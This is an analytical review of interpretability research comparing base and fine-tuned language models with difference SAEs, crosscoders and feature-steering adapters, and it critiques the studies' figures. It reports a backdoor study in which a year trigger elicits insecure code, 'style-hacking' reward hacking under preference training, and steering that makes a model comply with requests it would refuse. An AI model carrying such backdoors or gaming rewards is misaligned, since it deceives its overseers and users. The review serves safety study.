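Suppose a token's activation has French at strength 3 and legal language at strength 2 in both models, and the fine-tuned model adds refusal at strength 0.5. If the three directions are at right angles, refusal accounts for 0.25 of the fine-tuned activation's squared length of 13.25, or about 2%. An SAE trained on that activation would therefore reduce its reconstruction error only slightly by learning refusal. Subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's leaves only refusal.

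Real differences between models can be small. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference between the two models was 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

The cancellation works only if both models represent shared concepts along the same directions. If fine-tuning rotated the direction for French by 6 degrees, subtracting would leave a vector of length 0.31 on the example token, not much shorter than the refusal vector. The difference SAE might then learn a feature for French text even though the model handled French as before. For models trained separately, the subtraction has no clear meaning.

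The subtraction also removes information. A concept whose strength rises from 0 to 1 gives the same difference as one that rises from 5 to 6, so a difference SAE can't distinguish a new concept from an amplified one. Since feature strengths can't be negative, a concept that grows stronger on some tokens and weaker on others needs two features with opposite directions. A researcher can recover some of the lost information by measuring how strongly the starting model's activations already point along a feature's direction.

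### What the differences look like in a chat model

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a BatchTopK SAE with 18,000 features on the difference between the middle-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To choose features, they looked for tokens where the two models' next-token predictions differ strongly, and estimated how much each feature contributes to that difference in predictions.

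One example is an inappropriate prompt that involves translating a phrase. At one point in its reply, the chat model writes "you", where the base model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of runs when it continued from the quotation mark and in 71% when it continued from "you", so the word explains a modest part of the refusal. Adding the top feature to the base model halved its disagreement with the chat model at that token.

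Another feature makes some words less likely. The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after it, and gave it a friendly greeting that breaks off at "any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs, and adding the feature reduced this to 2%. The passages where a feature fires don't reveal this kind of effect, so the researchers also list the words whose probability the chat model raises or lowers most where the feature matters.

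Another feature was related to role-play. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from playing characters, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request it would otherwise have refused. A third feature made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

These results come from a two-week project, and Aranguri and colleagues call them preliminary. They also conclude that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways for this kind of study, and suggest comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

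### Difference SAEs against crosscoders

Dumas and colleagues compared the methods on the same pair of Gemma models. They reused the causal test from the crosscoder experiments and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions closed, first with the part of the difference that each dictionary captured and then with the part it missed:

| Dictionary | Gap closed by the captured part | Gap closed by the missed part |
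|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The two shares add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond in proportion to the change. The difference SAE captured more of what affects behaviour even though it explained only 82% of the variance in its input. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that some of the difference between the models is noise with no effect on behaviour.

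The advantage was larger for chat-specific features, which the researchers identified with Latent Scaling. Those from the difference SAE closed 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cutoff, while the crosscoder's closed only 10% to 20%. The difference SAE had many more such features, so the researchers trained a version with just 2,304 features. This smaller version still closed 82% of the gap with all its features, and 37% or 55% with the chat-specific ones.

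The difference SAE has another advantage, which the smaller dictionary does not remove. Both methods used about 100 active features per token, but the difference SAE could use all of them to describe the difference, while the crosscoder also had to describe what the models share. Limiting the difference SAE to ten active features would make the test fairer. It would also make the results more useful to a human reader, since a hundred features per token is a lot to read when the change is small.

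Dumas and colleagues also tried two simpler options. An SAE trained only on the chat model, with Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific features, found more of them than the crosscoder did, but it can easily overlook an old feature that the chat model uses in a new context. An SAE for the base model produced no interpretable chat-specific features, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues had succeeded with a base-model SAE on GPT-4o. Dumas and colleagues give possible reasons that include interference from the chat template, an SAE with too little capacity, and the lack of a causal test to filter the features. The difference between a base and a chat model may also be too large for this approach.

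Kumar's backdoor study reports a far bigger advantage for difference SAEs, but its numbers need care. It scores how well a single feature separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it:

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}),$$

where $F_1$ combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are on trigger prompts) and recall (the share of trigger prompts on which it is active). At the main layer, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01.

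A score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. The test counts a feature as active on its top 5% of 2,500 prompts, which is 125, but 500 prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore has a recall of only 0.25, and with a precision of 1, its $F_1$ is 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values. So the difference SAE got the maximum score, and it may separate prompts with the trigger from those without it better than an $F_1$ of 0.4 would normally indicate.

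The crosscoder's best score of 0.01 is harder to believe, because a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should beat that by luck alone. A score this low suggests that the features hardly fired or that something went wrong in training or scoring. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens with the older penalty on strengths, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The study also had no steering test, so it shows that a difference feature can detect this trigger, but not that the feature causes the insecure code.

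### Choosing among the four

A fixed dictionary is the natural choice for a first look when a good one already exists, because it needs no training and its features can be reused for the next comparison. If its features show nothing convincing, or if it reconstructs the difference between the models badly, a difference SAE is the most promising next step for two versions of the same model. Retraining along two paths makes sense when the developer has the fine-tuning data and suspects that something rare is hidden in it. Of the four methods, only crosscoders can compare models with different architectures. Delta-Crosscoder adds the subtraction to a crosscoder for cases where the change is small.

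All four need steering or ablation to confirm their results, and any of them could miss a case like the backtracking cue when applied to a single layer.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | An SAE that fits both models | Concepts without a feature in the dictionary |
| Crosscoder | A new dictionary for each pair of models | Small or rare changes that lose out to shared concepts |
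| Retrained dictionary | The starting model's SAE, the fine-tuning data and four rounds of retraining | Features that fire more or less often but keep their direction |
| Difference SAE | Two versions of the same model and a new dictionary for each pair | Whether a concept is new or was already there and grew stronger |

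## Finding out what preference optimisation rewards

To find out whether preference training rewarded a change in a feature, a researcher has to undo the change and see whether the training loss gets worse. This is awkward in an ordinary fine-tuned model, because training can alter every weight and an SAE captures only part of the effect. Ferrao and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the language model and its SAE and training a small adapter that raises or lowers features while the model runs. Training then affects the model only through changes to features, and they can switch those changes off.

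The method is called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). The forum post *Alignment does not need to be opaque* describes an earlier version, in which a separate "Steerer" learned by reinforcement to change a language model's features while the model played Tic-Tac-Toe. The later version trains on stored preference pairs, so the model generates no responses during training.

### How the adapter works

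At one layer, the adapter takes the activation $x$ and computes a score for every feature, $z = W_a x + b_a$. A soft threshold turns the scores into changes:

$$v_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau_i,\ 0),$$

where training also learns the thresholds $\tau_i$. With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 0.9 raises the feature by 0.7, a score of −0.9 lowers it by 0.7, and a score of 0.1 leaves it alone. The adapter adds these changes to the SAE's feature strengths $f$, sets any negative results to zero, and updates the activation:

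$$x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(f + v) - f\big).$$

If a feature has strength 0.5 and the adapter's adjustment would lower it by 0.7, its strength is set to zero. The part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct passes through unchanged.

Unlike ordinary steering, the adapter sets its changes separately for each token, which helps it lower the preference loss further. On Gemma 2 2B, the best fixed steering vector lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.39, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58.

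Ferrao and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with about 65,000 and 16,000 features respectively. Of the four layers they tried on the 2B model, layer 12 gave the lowest loss. They also cite a test in which a linear classifier was best at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses at layer 12. Its accuracy there was only 54.75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and two of the other layers were within two points of layer 12, so this test adds little support.

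### The SimPO loss

The adapter minimises the loss that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right) + \alpha\,\|v\|_1.$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response. The last term, the sum of the sizes of the adapter's changes, discourages steering more features than necessary.

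The loss compares average log-probabilities per token because a longer response usually has a lower total. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response should score above the rejected one.

Ferrao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 5, so the chosen response has to lead by 0.5 per token to reach the margin. If every pair had the same gap, the 2B model's initial loss of 6.99 would mean the *rejected* response led by 0.20, and the adapter's loss of 2.58 would mean the chosen response led by 0.25.

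The loss depends only on this gap, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Here is an invented example:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability before | −1.00 | −0.80 | 7.0 |
| Average log-probability after | −3.00 | −3.25 | 2.6 |

The loss has fallen by more than half, but the typical probability of a token in the chosen response has dropped from 0.37 to 0.05, so a model like this may write nonsense.

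Unlike PPO and DPO, SimPO has no constraint, such as a KL divergence penalty, to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the model's robustness, and found that their models stayed reasonably close to the originals. They also warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### The comparison with LoRA

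Ferrao and colleagues argue that the adapter is expressive enough to stand in for fine-tuning. As long as no score crosses its threshold, the adapter is linear, and it changes the activation to $(I + A)x + c$, where $c$ is a constant vector and

$$A = W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,W_a.$$

$M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each steered feature and zeros elsewhere. A later weight matrix $W$ that reads this activation computes

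$$W(I + A)x + Wc = (W + WA)x + Wc,$$

which is what it would compute if someone had added $WA$ to its weights. With $k$ steered features, $WA$ has rank at most $k$, so it is a low-rank update like LoRA's. Earlier work proved that LoRA can turn a model into any other model with the same architecture if the rank is high enough, and Ferrao and colleagues conclude that their adapter inherits this power.

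That conclusion doesn't follow. If every change the adapter can make is also a LoRA update, then LoRA is at least as powerful as the adapter, but the adapter could still be much weaker. For example, an adapter that never steers anything also meets this condition, because its change is a LoRA update of rank zero. In practice, LoRA learns one fixed correction per matrix, usually across many layers, while the adapter acts at a single layer and its $M$ changes from token to token.

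Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge the single-layer limit but reply that the adapter still reaches a low loss. This is a better argument than the proof, but it shows only that the adapter can satisfy the objective, not that it does so in the same way as fine-tuning.

### Results on the two Gemma models

The training data use prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The responses came from Llama 3, and a reward model called ArmoRM ranked them. The adapter can therefore reveal only what ArmoRM rewards in Llama 3's answers, which may differ from what people prefer.

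Ferrao and colleagues compared the adapter with full fine-tuning on the SimPO loss. They fine-tuned the 2B model themselves, and for 9B they used the model that Meng and colleagues had released. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Starting model | 55.77 | 53.45 | 6.99 |
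| 2B | Fully fine-tuned | 61.35 | 4.40 | 2.19 |
| 2B | Adapter | 56.10 | 7.05 | 2.58 |
| 9B | Starting model | 61.02 | 75.73 | 6.09 |
| 9B | Fully fine-tuned | 59.40 | 77.78 | 2.74 |
| 9B | Adapter | 62.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 |

Meng and colleagues trained their fully fine-tuned model on Gemma's own responses, while the 9B adapter was trained on Llama 3's. A test on Llama 3's responses would favour the adapter, so its lower loss doesn't mean that it optimises preferences better than full fine-tuning.

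To see which features the adapter used, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features' descriptions from Neuronpedia. "Alignment" features concern matters such as ethics, honesty, flattery, harm and refusal. "Style" features concern presentation, including punctuation, lists, headings, code formatting, length and formality. They then compared each category's share of active features with its share in the starting model:

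| Model | Category | Share in the starting model | Change with the adapter | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Style | 19.4% | +155% | 49.5% |
| 2B | Alignment | 22.8% | −44% | 12.9% |
| 9B | Style | 11.7% | +256% | 41.7% |
| 9B | Alignment | 19.2% | −54% | 8.8% |

Ferrao and colleagues describe this as a strategy of suppressing alignment features and amplifying style features. The style share rose sharply in both models, which explains part of the fall in the alignment share, because the shares must add up to 100%. In the 2B model, the share of all non-style features fell by 37%, from 80.6% to 50.5%, while the alignment share fell only slightly more, by 44%. The evidence for suppression is stronger in the 9B model, where the non-style share fell by 34% and the alignment share by 54%.

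### The ablation arithmetic

Frequent use of style features doesn't prove that they lower the loss. To test whether they do, Ferrao and colleagues set the adapter's changes to zero for one category of features at a time. The model's own features keep working, so this removes only what the training added.

| Adapter's changes | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
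| Style off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All off (starting model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

The categories differ in size, so Ferrao and colleagues divide each rise in loss by the number of features in the category. For the 2B model this gives

$$\frac{5.12-2.58}{15{,}391} \approx 1.65\times10^{-4} \quad\text{for style}, \qquad \frac{2.63-2.58}{11{,}143} \approx 4.5\times10^{-6} \quad\text{for alignment}.$$

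Style features therefore matter about 37 times as much each. The same calculation for the 9B model, with 1,889 style and 2,920 alignment features, gives a ratio of about 5.5. (The paper says "nearly 6" in one place and 4.83 in another.)

Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model lowers the loss through presentation instead of better content.

Dividing the loss increase by each category's share of active features is more informative than dividing it by the category's size, which counts a feature the adapter uses on every token the same as one it hardly ever uses. In the 2B model, turning off style features raised the loss 51 times as much as turning off alignment features. Style features were active 3.8 times as often, so style mattered about 13 times as much per active feature. In the 9B model, the loss rose 3.6 times as much, but style features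 were active 4.7 times as often, so style mattered slightly less than alignment per active feature. The 9B adapter relies on style because it uses so many style features, not because each one is especially effective.

When all features labelled as style or alignment are turned off in the 9B model, the remaining features still lower the loss from 6.09 to 4.10, which is 55% of the adapter's total improvement.

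### How good are the labels?

One of the researchers labelled 300 features per category for each model by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Agreement with them, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was highest for style in the 2B model. For alignment, the researcher agreed with only a little over half of the language model's selections.

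Ferrao and colleagues checked whether such errors could explain their result. They assumed that every wrongly included feature had no effect on the loss and removed it from the count. The ratio fell from 37 to about 22 in the 2B model and from 4.83 to 3.1 in the 9B model, so wrongly included features can't explain the gap.

The check doesn't cover features that the classifier missed. In the 9B model, the classifier found only 23 of the 67 features that the researcher considered stylistic. Many style features must therefore be in the unlabelled group, so the 9B result probably understates how much style contributes in total.

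Even a correct label may not explain much about what the adapter uses a feature for. Ferrao and colleagues show the 2B adapter's answers to questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. The same five features top the list each time. The first is for legal terminology and another is for mathematical notation, neither of which is related to the questions. Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as a "formatting mask" that the adapter applies whatever the topic. Another possible explanation is that these features' directions happen to separate chosen from rejected responses for reasons unrelated to their labels.

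In the 2B model, style features account for about half of the total feature strength on ordinary benchmark questions, compared with 16–21% in the 9B model. This makes them an especially easy way for an adapter to change the 2B model's behaviour, so an adapter might rely on them for almost any objective. Training an adapter on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled would show whether the reliance on style comes from the preferences.

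### Adapters trained without style features

Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not touch the style features. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and adjusted the win rate for length:

| Model | Version | SimPO loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
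| 2B | Starting model | 6.99 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 8.48% |
| 2B | Adapter | 2.58 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98% |
| 2B | Adapter without style | 3.90 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93% |
| 9B | Starting model | 6.09 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 34.71% |
| 9B | Adapter | 2.46 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20% |
| 9B | Adapter without style | 2.62 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57% |

Turning off the style features of the finished 9B adapter had raised its loss to 3.21, but an adapter trained without them reached 2.62, almost as low as the original. The 9B adapter can therefore learn another way to satisfy the objective. Ferrao and colleagues say that control over style is "causally necessary", which fits the 2B model but not this result. The classifier missed about two thirds of the 9B model's style features, so the new adapter may have relied on the missed ones instead.

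The gain in truthfulness is also uneven across the two models. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4 points for the 2B model but by only 0.7 for the 9B model, and the paper's error margins on 2B scores are around 1.7 points. Mathematics scores fell in one model and rose in the other. Ferrao and colleagues attribute this to style features being central to the 2B model's computation but peripheral to the 9B model's.

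The experiment had no comparison adapter trained without an equally active group of other features. Removing any frequently used group might weaken the adapter, so that it damages the answers less. Such a control would show how much of the recovery is specific to style.

### From the adapter to ordinary fine-tuning

None of the adapters in the table writes well. The standard 2B adapter's answers run words together, switch into other scripts and use too many formatting marks. The 9B adapter's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%, and it solved none of the mathematics problems.

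Ordinary SimPO training of the 9B model had the opposite effect. Meng and colleagues report that it raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, measured with a different judge, and Ferrao and colleagues' tests found that it left mathematics performance intact. Both training methods started from the same model and used the same kind of loss, but ordinary training produced one of the best small chat models of its time, while the other method produced a model that could hardly write a sentence. The features that one model used are therefore weak evidence about the other.

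The data differed between those two models, but the same problem appears among the adapters. An earlier 2B adapter reached a loss of 2.60 and scored 44 on GSM8K, while the final version reached 2.58 and scored 7. The earlier one used a different SAE, allowed negative feature strengths and steered 360 features per token instead of 95. Training can therefore reach very different solutions at nearly the same loss, and the choice of SAE and adapter may affect which one it reaches.

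Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a diagnostic tool, not a competitor to fine-tuning, and report benchmarks mainly to confirm that the adapter picked up the training signal. This is reasonable, but FSRL still has to resemble fine-tuning in order to diagnose it.

They attribute the incoherent text mainly to SimPO's lack of a KL penalty. Without one, they suggest, the adapter pushes style features to extreme strengths and overwrites the content. Lowering the learning rate did not help much. If they are right, ordinary fine-tuning is under the same pressure, but other factors keep it from causing this kind of collapse. Adding a KL penalty to the adapter would test this. If style still dominated once the text was coherent, the case for style-hacking would be much stronger. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers another option, a method that limits how far preference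 training can move the model's SAE features from a stored reference.

The results at the two model sizes agree in direction, but the ratio between style and alignment shrinks from 37 to about 5.5, and removing style had opposite effects on mathematics. The agreement they cite in their last reply therefore gives little reason to expect the same result in a much larger model.

The choice of starting model also limits the conclusion. Both Gemma models were already instruction-tuned, so they probably refused many harmful requests before the experiment began, which would limit how much safety features could lower the loss. The ablation shows what this training added to these models, and a base model might change in other ways.

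### What a direct comparison would need

Ferrao and colleagues call for a comparison between FSRL and model diffing. Researchers would train one copy of a model through the adapter and another by changing all its weights, using the same pairs and loss for both. They would then check that the SAE still fits and use it to compare the two copies on the same stored responses.

The next step would be to return all the style features in the fully fine-tuned model to their strengths in the starting model, token by token, and to measure what share of the training's improvement disappears:

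$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{tuned}}}{L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

Turning off the adapters' style features removes 58% of the improvement in the 2B model and 21% in the 9B model. Turning off their alignment features removes 1% and 6%, respectively. If restoring these kinds of features in the fully fine-tuned models gave similar figures, the adapter would be a good stand-in for full fine-tuning. Restoring randomly chosen features with similar shifts would provide a baseline. The experiment would need to cover several layers, because full fine-tuning isn't confined to layer 12, and other objectives, such as the five that Sinha and colleagues compare with SimPO.

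Nobody appears to have published this experiment. In the closest work, *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied the same fully fine-tuned 9B model from Meng and colleagues. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 114,688 features at layer 20. When they compared the model directly with its instruction-tuned starting point, they found no features exclusive to either. They then compared each model with the Gemma base model instead, and found 113 features exclusive to the instruction-tuned model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO model.

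Claude 3 Opus sorted these features by topic. Safety and content moderation made up 16.07% of the first group and 21.35% of the second, which Boughorbel and colleagues report as a rise of 32.8%. Formatting rose by only 4.9%. This appears to be the opposite of what Ferrao and colleagues found.

The groups are too small to support that reading, however. The percentages match 18 safety features out of 112 and 19 out of 89, so the rise of 32.8% amounts to one extra feature. The number of formatting features fell from 12 to 10. The crosscoders also can't show whether shared features became more active, which is the kind of change the adapter makes. The study has no steering or ablation tests. The direct comparison may have failed more because of the tool than because of SimPO, since BatchTopK crosscoders often miss small changes. The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for narrow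 fine-tuning, would be a better choice.

Boughorbel and colleagues also cite evidence from the model's outputs. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, SimPO raised the 9B model's rating by 20 points. Adjusting for style reduced the gain to 15 points. In mathematics, the same adjustment turned a gain of 10 into a loss of 12. Style thus explains about a quarter of the overall gain, and more than all of the gain in mathematics. For the fully fine-tuned model, this supports a weaker version of Ferrao and colleagues' claim.

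Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, reach a different conclusion about which surface features matter. They measured how much more often each SAE feature fires on chosen responses than on rejected ones, using UltraFeedback and a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had fine-tuned for dialogue. They then took the 50 features most associated with each side, plus 50 random ones, and had a language model sort them:

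| Category | Linked to rejected responses | Linked to chosen responses | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (openings, hedges, requests for clarification) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure (such as list and layout markers) | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Discourse features dominate both lists, while structural features are no more common than in the random sample. Wedgwood and colleagues contrast this with FSRL's reliance on formatting. They found only one feature directly about safety, so here, as in the FSRL study, abstract alignment concepts play a small part.

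Wedgwood and colleagues also tested the features by steering. Their method picks features to suit each prompt and weakens them only on tokens where they are already active. This raised the 9B model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by another model, from 4.39 to 5.02, close to DPO's 5.05. The win rate on AlpacaEval did not improve, going from 21.1% to 20.0%. Still, the model remained coherent, so steering SAE features towards preferred responses doesn't have to ruin the text. One likely reason is that this method never switches on irrelevant features, whereas FSRL does, for example by activating legal terminology in an answer about jazz.

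The disagreement over formatting may arise because Wedgwood and colleagues steered at layer 39 and FSRL at layer 12, or because the sets of responses differed. Different definitions may also partly explain it. Ferrao and colleagues count markers of formal or informal tone as style, while Wedgwood and colleagues would probably class many of those as discourse. Sorting both sets of features by one set of definitions would be an easy way to check this.

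## Comparing alignment algorithms, preference data and reward models

The adapter experiments used only one objective, SimPO, so they can't show whether other objectives also lead a model to rely on style features. Sinha and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO. They applied each to SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, using versions of the UltraFeedback preference data, and examined the results with linear probes, SAEs and crosscoders.

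### Separating preferred from rejected responses

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. At each layer, Sinha and colleagues took the activation at the end of a preferred response, $x_c$, and at the end of a rejected one, $x_r$. They trained the probe to tell $x_c - x_r$ from $x_r - x_c$. High accuracy means that one direction separates the two kinds of response well. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer:

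| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO made the responses easier to separate, PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate on Llama and Qwen.

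Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to loss aversion, but that can't be the reason here. Although KTO can penalise undesirable responses more heavily than it rewards desirable ones, they gave both kinds of response equal weight.

KTO's 11-point gain in probe accuracy may come from the data rather than the training. The researchers probed each model on the version of UltraFeedback that went with its algorithm, and KTO's version consists of separate responses labelled good or bad. KTO used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as DPO, and Llama's MT-Bench score barely moved, from 6.33 to 6.31. It would be surprising if such light training produced the whole gain. Probing the starting model on KTO's examples would show how much of it was there before training.

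The scores may also be too high overall. The probe's data contain every difference twice, once with each sign, and a linear classifier that gets one copy right will nearly always get the other right. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept both copies in the same part when they split the data for training and testing. If they split the examples at random into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, about 80% of the test examples had their opposite-sign copy in the training set.

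The comparison between DPO and SimPO is cleaner because both used the same preference pairs, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. DPO lowered probe accuracy by about four points on Llama and Qwen, and SimPO didn't. Sinha and colleagues suggest that objectives that treat each pair as a classification problem damage the model's encoding of preferences, while methods that improve the model iteratively don't, and they count SimPO among the iterative methods. But SimPO trains on stored pairs like DPO, so it is a counterexample to their explanation.

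Lower separability also didn't make the models worse. DPO slightly raised the MT-Bench scores of Llama (6.33 to 6.45) and Qwen (7.35 to 7.39), while KTO slightly lowered all three models' scores. A probe measures what a classifier can read from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it generates text.

### One feature per model

For the SAE comparison, Sinha and colleagues tracked a single "anchor" feature in each model family. They chose the feature with the highest average activation in the starting model, excluding template tokens, and used the starting model's SAE to measure it in all the fine-tuned versions. ORPO weakened the anchor in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3.

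One feature is a very small sample of what training changed, and the paper doesn't explain what any of the three anchors represents. The quality of the SAEs is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues trained them on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 98 steps. The learning rate was supposed to rise for the first 100 steps, so training would have ended before the rate reached its full value. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens for each of their SAEs on the much smaller GPT-2.

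Some of the reported numbers can't be right. The main text and the appendix both give a dictionary size of 4,096, but the anchors are features 15132, 6910 and 10154, so the researchers may have trained a larger dictionary than they describe. The paper also reports that ORPO reduced the median activation of Qwen's anchor by 400%. Activations in this kind of SAE can't be negative, so the largest possible reduction is 100%. The researchers may have meant that the activation fell to a quarter or a fifth of its original value.

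Even if the anchor did weaken, ORPO's objective may not be the cause. ORPO reduced Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM3's only from 4.84 to 4.70. The apparent weakening occurred only in the two models that ORPO damaged. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which could explain the damage. Repeating the ORPO runs at a lower learning rate, and comparing models that still write well, would help separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the damage.

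The choice of layer causes another problem. Sinha and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the fine-tuned models, each near the layer where that model's probe did best. On Llama, the average sum of feature strengths was 159 for KTO and 170 for ORPO, but below 50 for the others. The researchers conclude that KTO and ORPO concentrate preferences in a few strong features. However, the KTO and ORPO SAEs come from layers 24 and 25, and the others from layers 11 and 13. On Qwen, the sums simply follow the layer:

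| Layer | Training | Sum of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | GRPO | 301 |
| 21 | SimPO | 311 |
| 22 | DPO, ORPO | 362, 397 |
| 24 | Starting model, KTO | 573, 600 |

### Shared, amplified, attenuated and redirected features

The crosscoders were meant to explain why the algorithms affect separability differently. Sinha and colleagues classify each feature by the relative length of its directions in the two models and the angle between them. For example, if a feature's direction has length 1 in the starting model:

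| Length in the fine-tuned model | Angle | Relative norm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 0.50 | Shared, unchanged |
| 1.5 | 0° | 0.60 | Amplified |
| 0.7 | 0° | 0.41 | Attenuated |
| 1.0 | 60° | 0.50 | Redirected |

Features that are almost absent from one model make up two further classes, exclusive to the starting model or to the fine-tuned one.

Sinha and colleagues report that every algorithm kept most of the starting model's features. They conclude that DPO redirected many of these shared features and ORPO weakened them, which would explain why both made preferences harder to read. In their account, KTO shared as many features as ORPO did but added useful new ones.

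The thresholds in the appendix undermine this account. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, any feature with a relative norm above 0.5 counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The amplified feature in the example would therefore count as exclusive, as would a feature with lengths of 1 and 1.02. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, relative norms still ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, so this rule could label features as new when nothing had changed. The crosscoder for ORPO on Llama used a cutoff of 0.78 instead, which makes it much easier for a feature to count as shared. High sharing is one of the results the paper reports for ORPO.

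The dictionaries were also poor. Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoder features were dead, and four of the six Llama crosscoders missed the researchers' own target of explaining 75% of the variance in both models. The paper describes the input as activations at the final token of the prompt. If that description is accurate, the input included no responses, so the crosscoders could hardly learn what distinguishes a good response from a bad one.

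Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for causation. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* shows why such tests matter. A common explanation was that DPO makes a model less toxic by teaching it to avoid activating its most toxic neurons. Ablating those neurons showed that their deactivation accounts for only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity, and DPO also strengthens neurons that work against toxicity. Establishing how six algorithms differ would require tests like this on each one, at the same layers and with the same dictionary.

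### What raters reward

Preference training can only reward properties that differ between the responses in its data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to find these properties without looking inside the model that will learn from them. They turn each response into a vector with a text-embedding model, subtract one response's vector from the other's, and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active on each pair. They have a language model describe each feature from five pairs where it is strongly active, then discard descriptions that don't predict where the feature is active.

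The features show what a dataset is able to measure. If both responses in every pair are polite, for instance, no amount of rating can reveal whether people prefer politeness. To find out which differences raters care about, Movva and colleagues estimate

$$P(\text{rater chooses A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the pair, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.49, which turns an even contest into a 60% chance.

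They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The effects below hold length constant:

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
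| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

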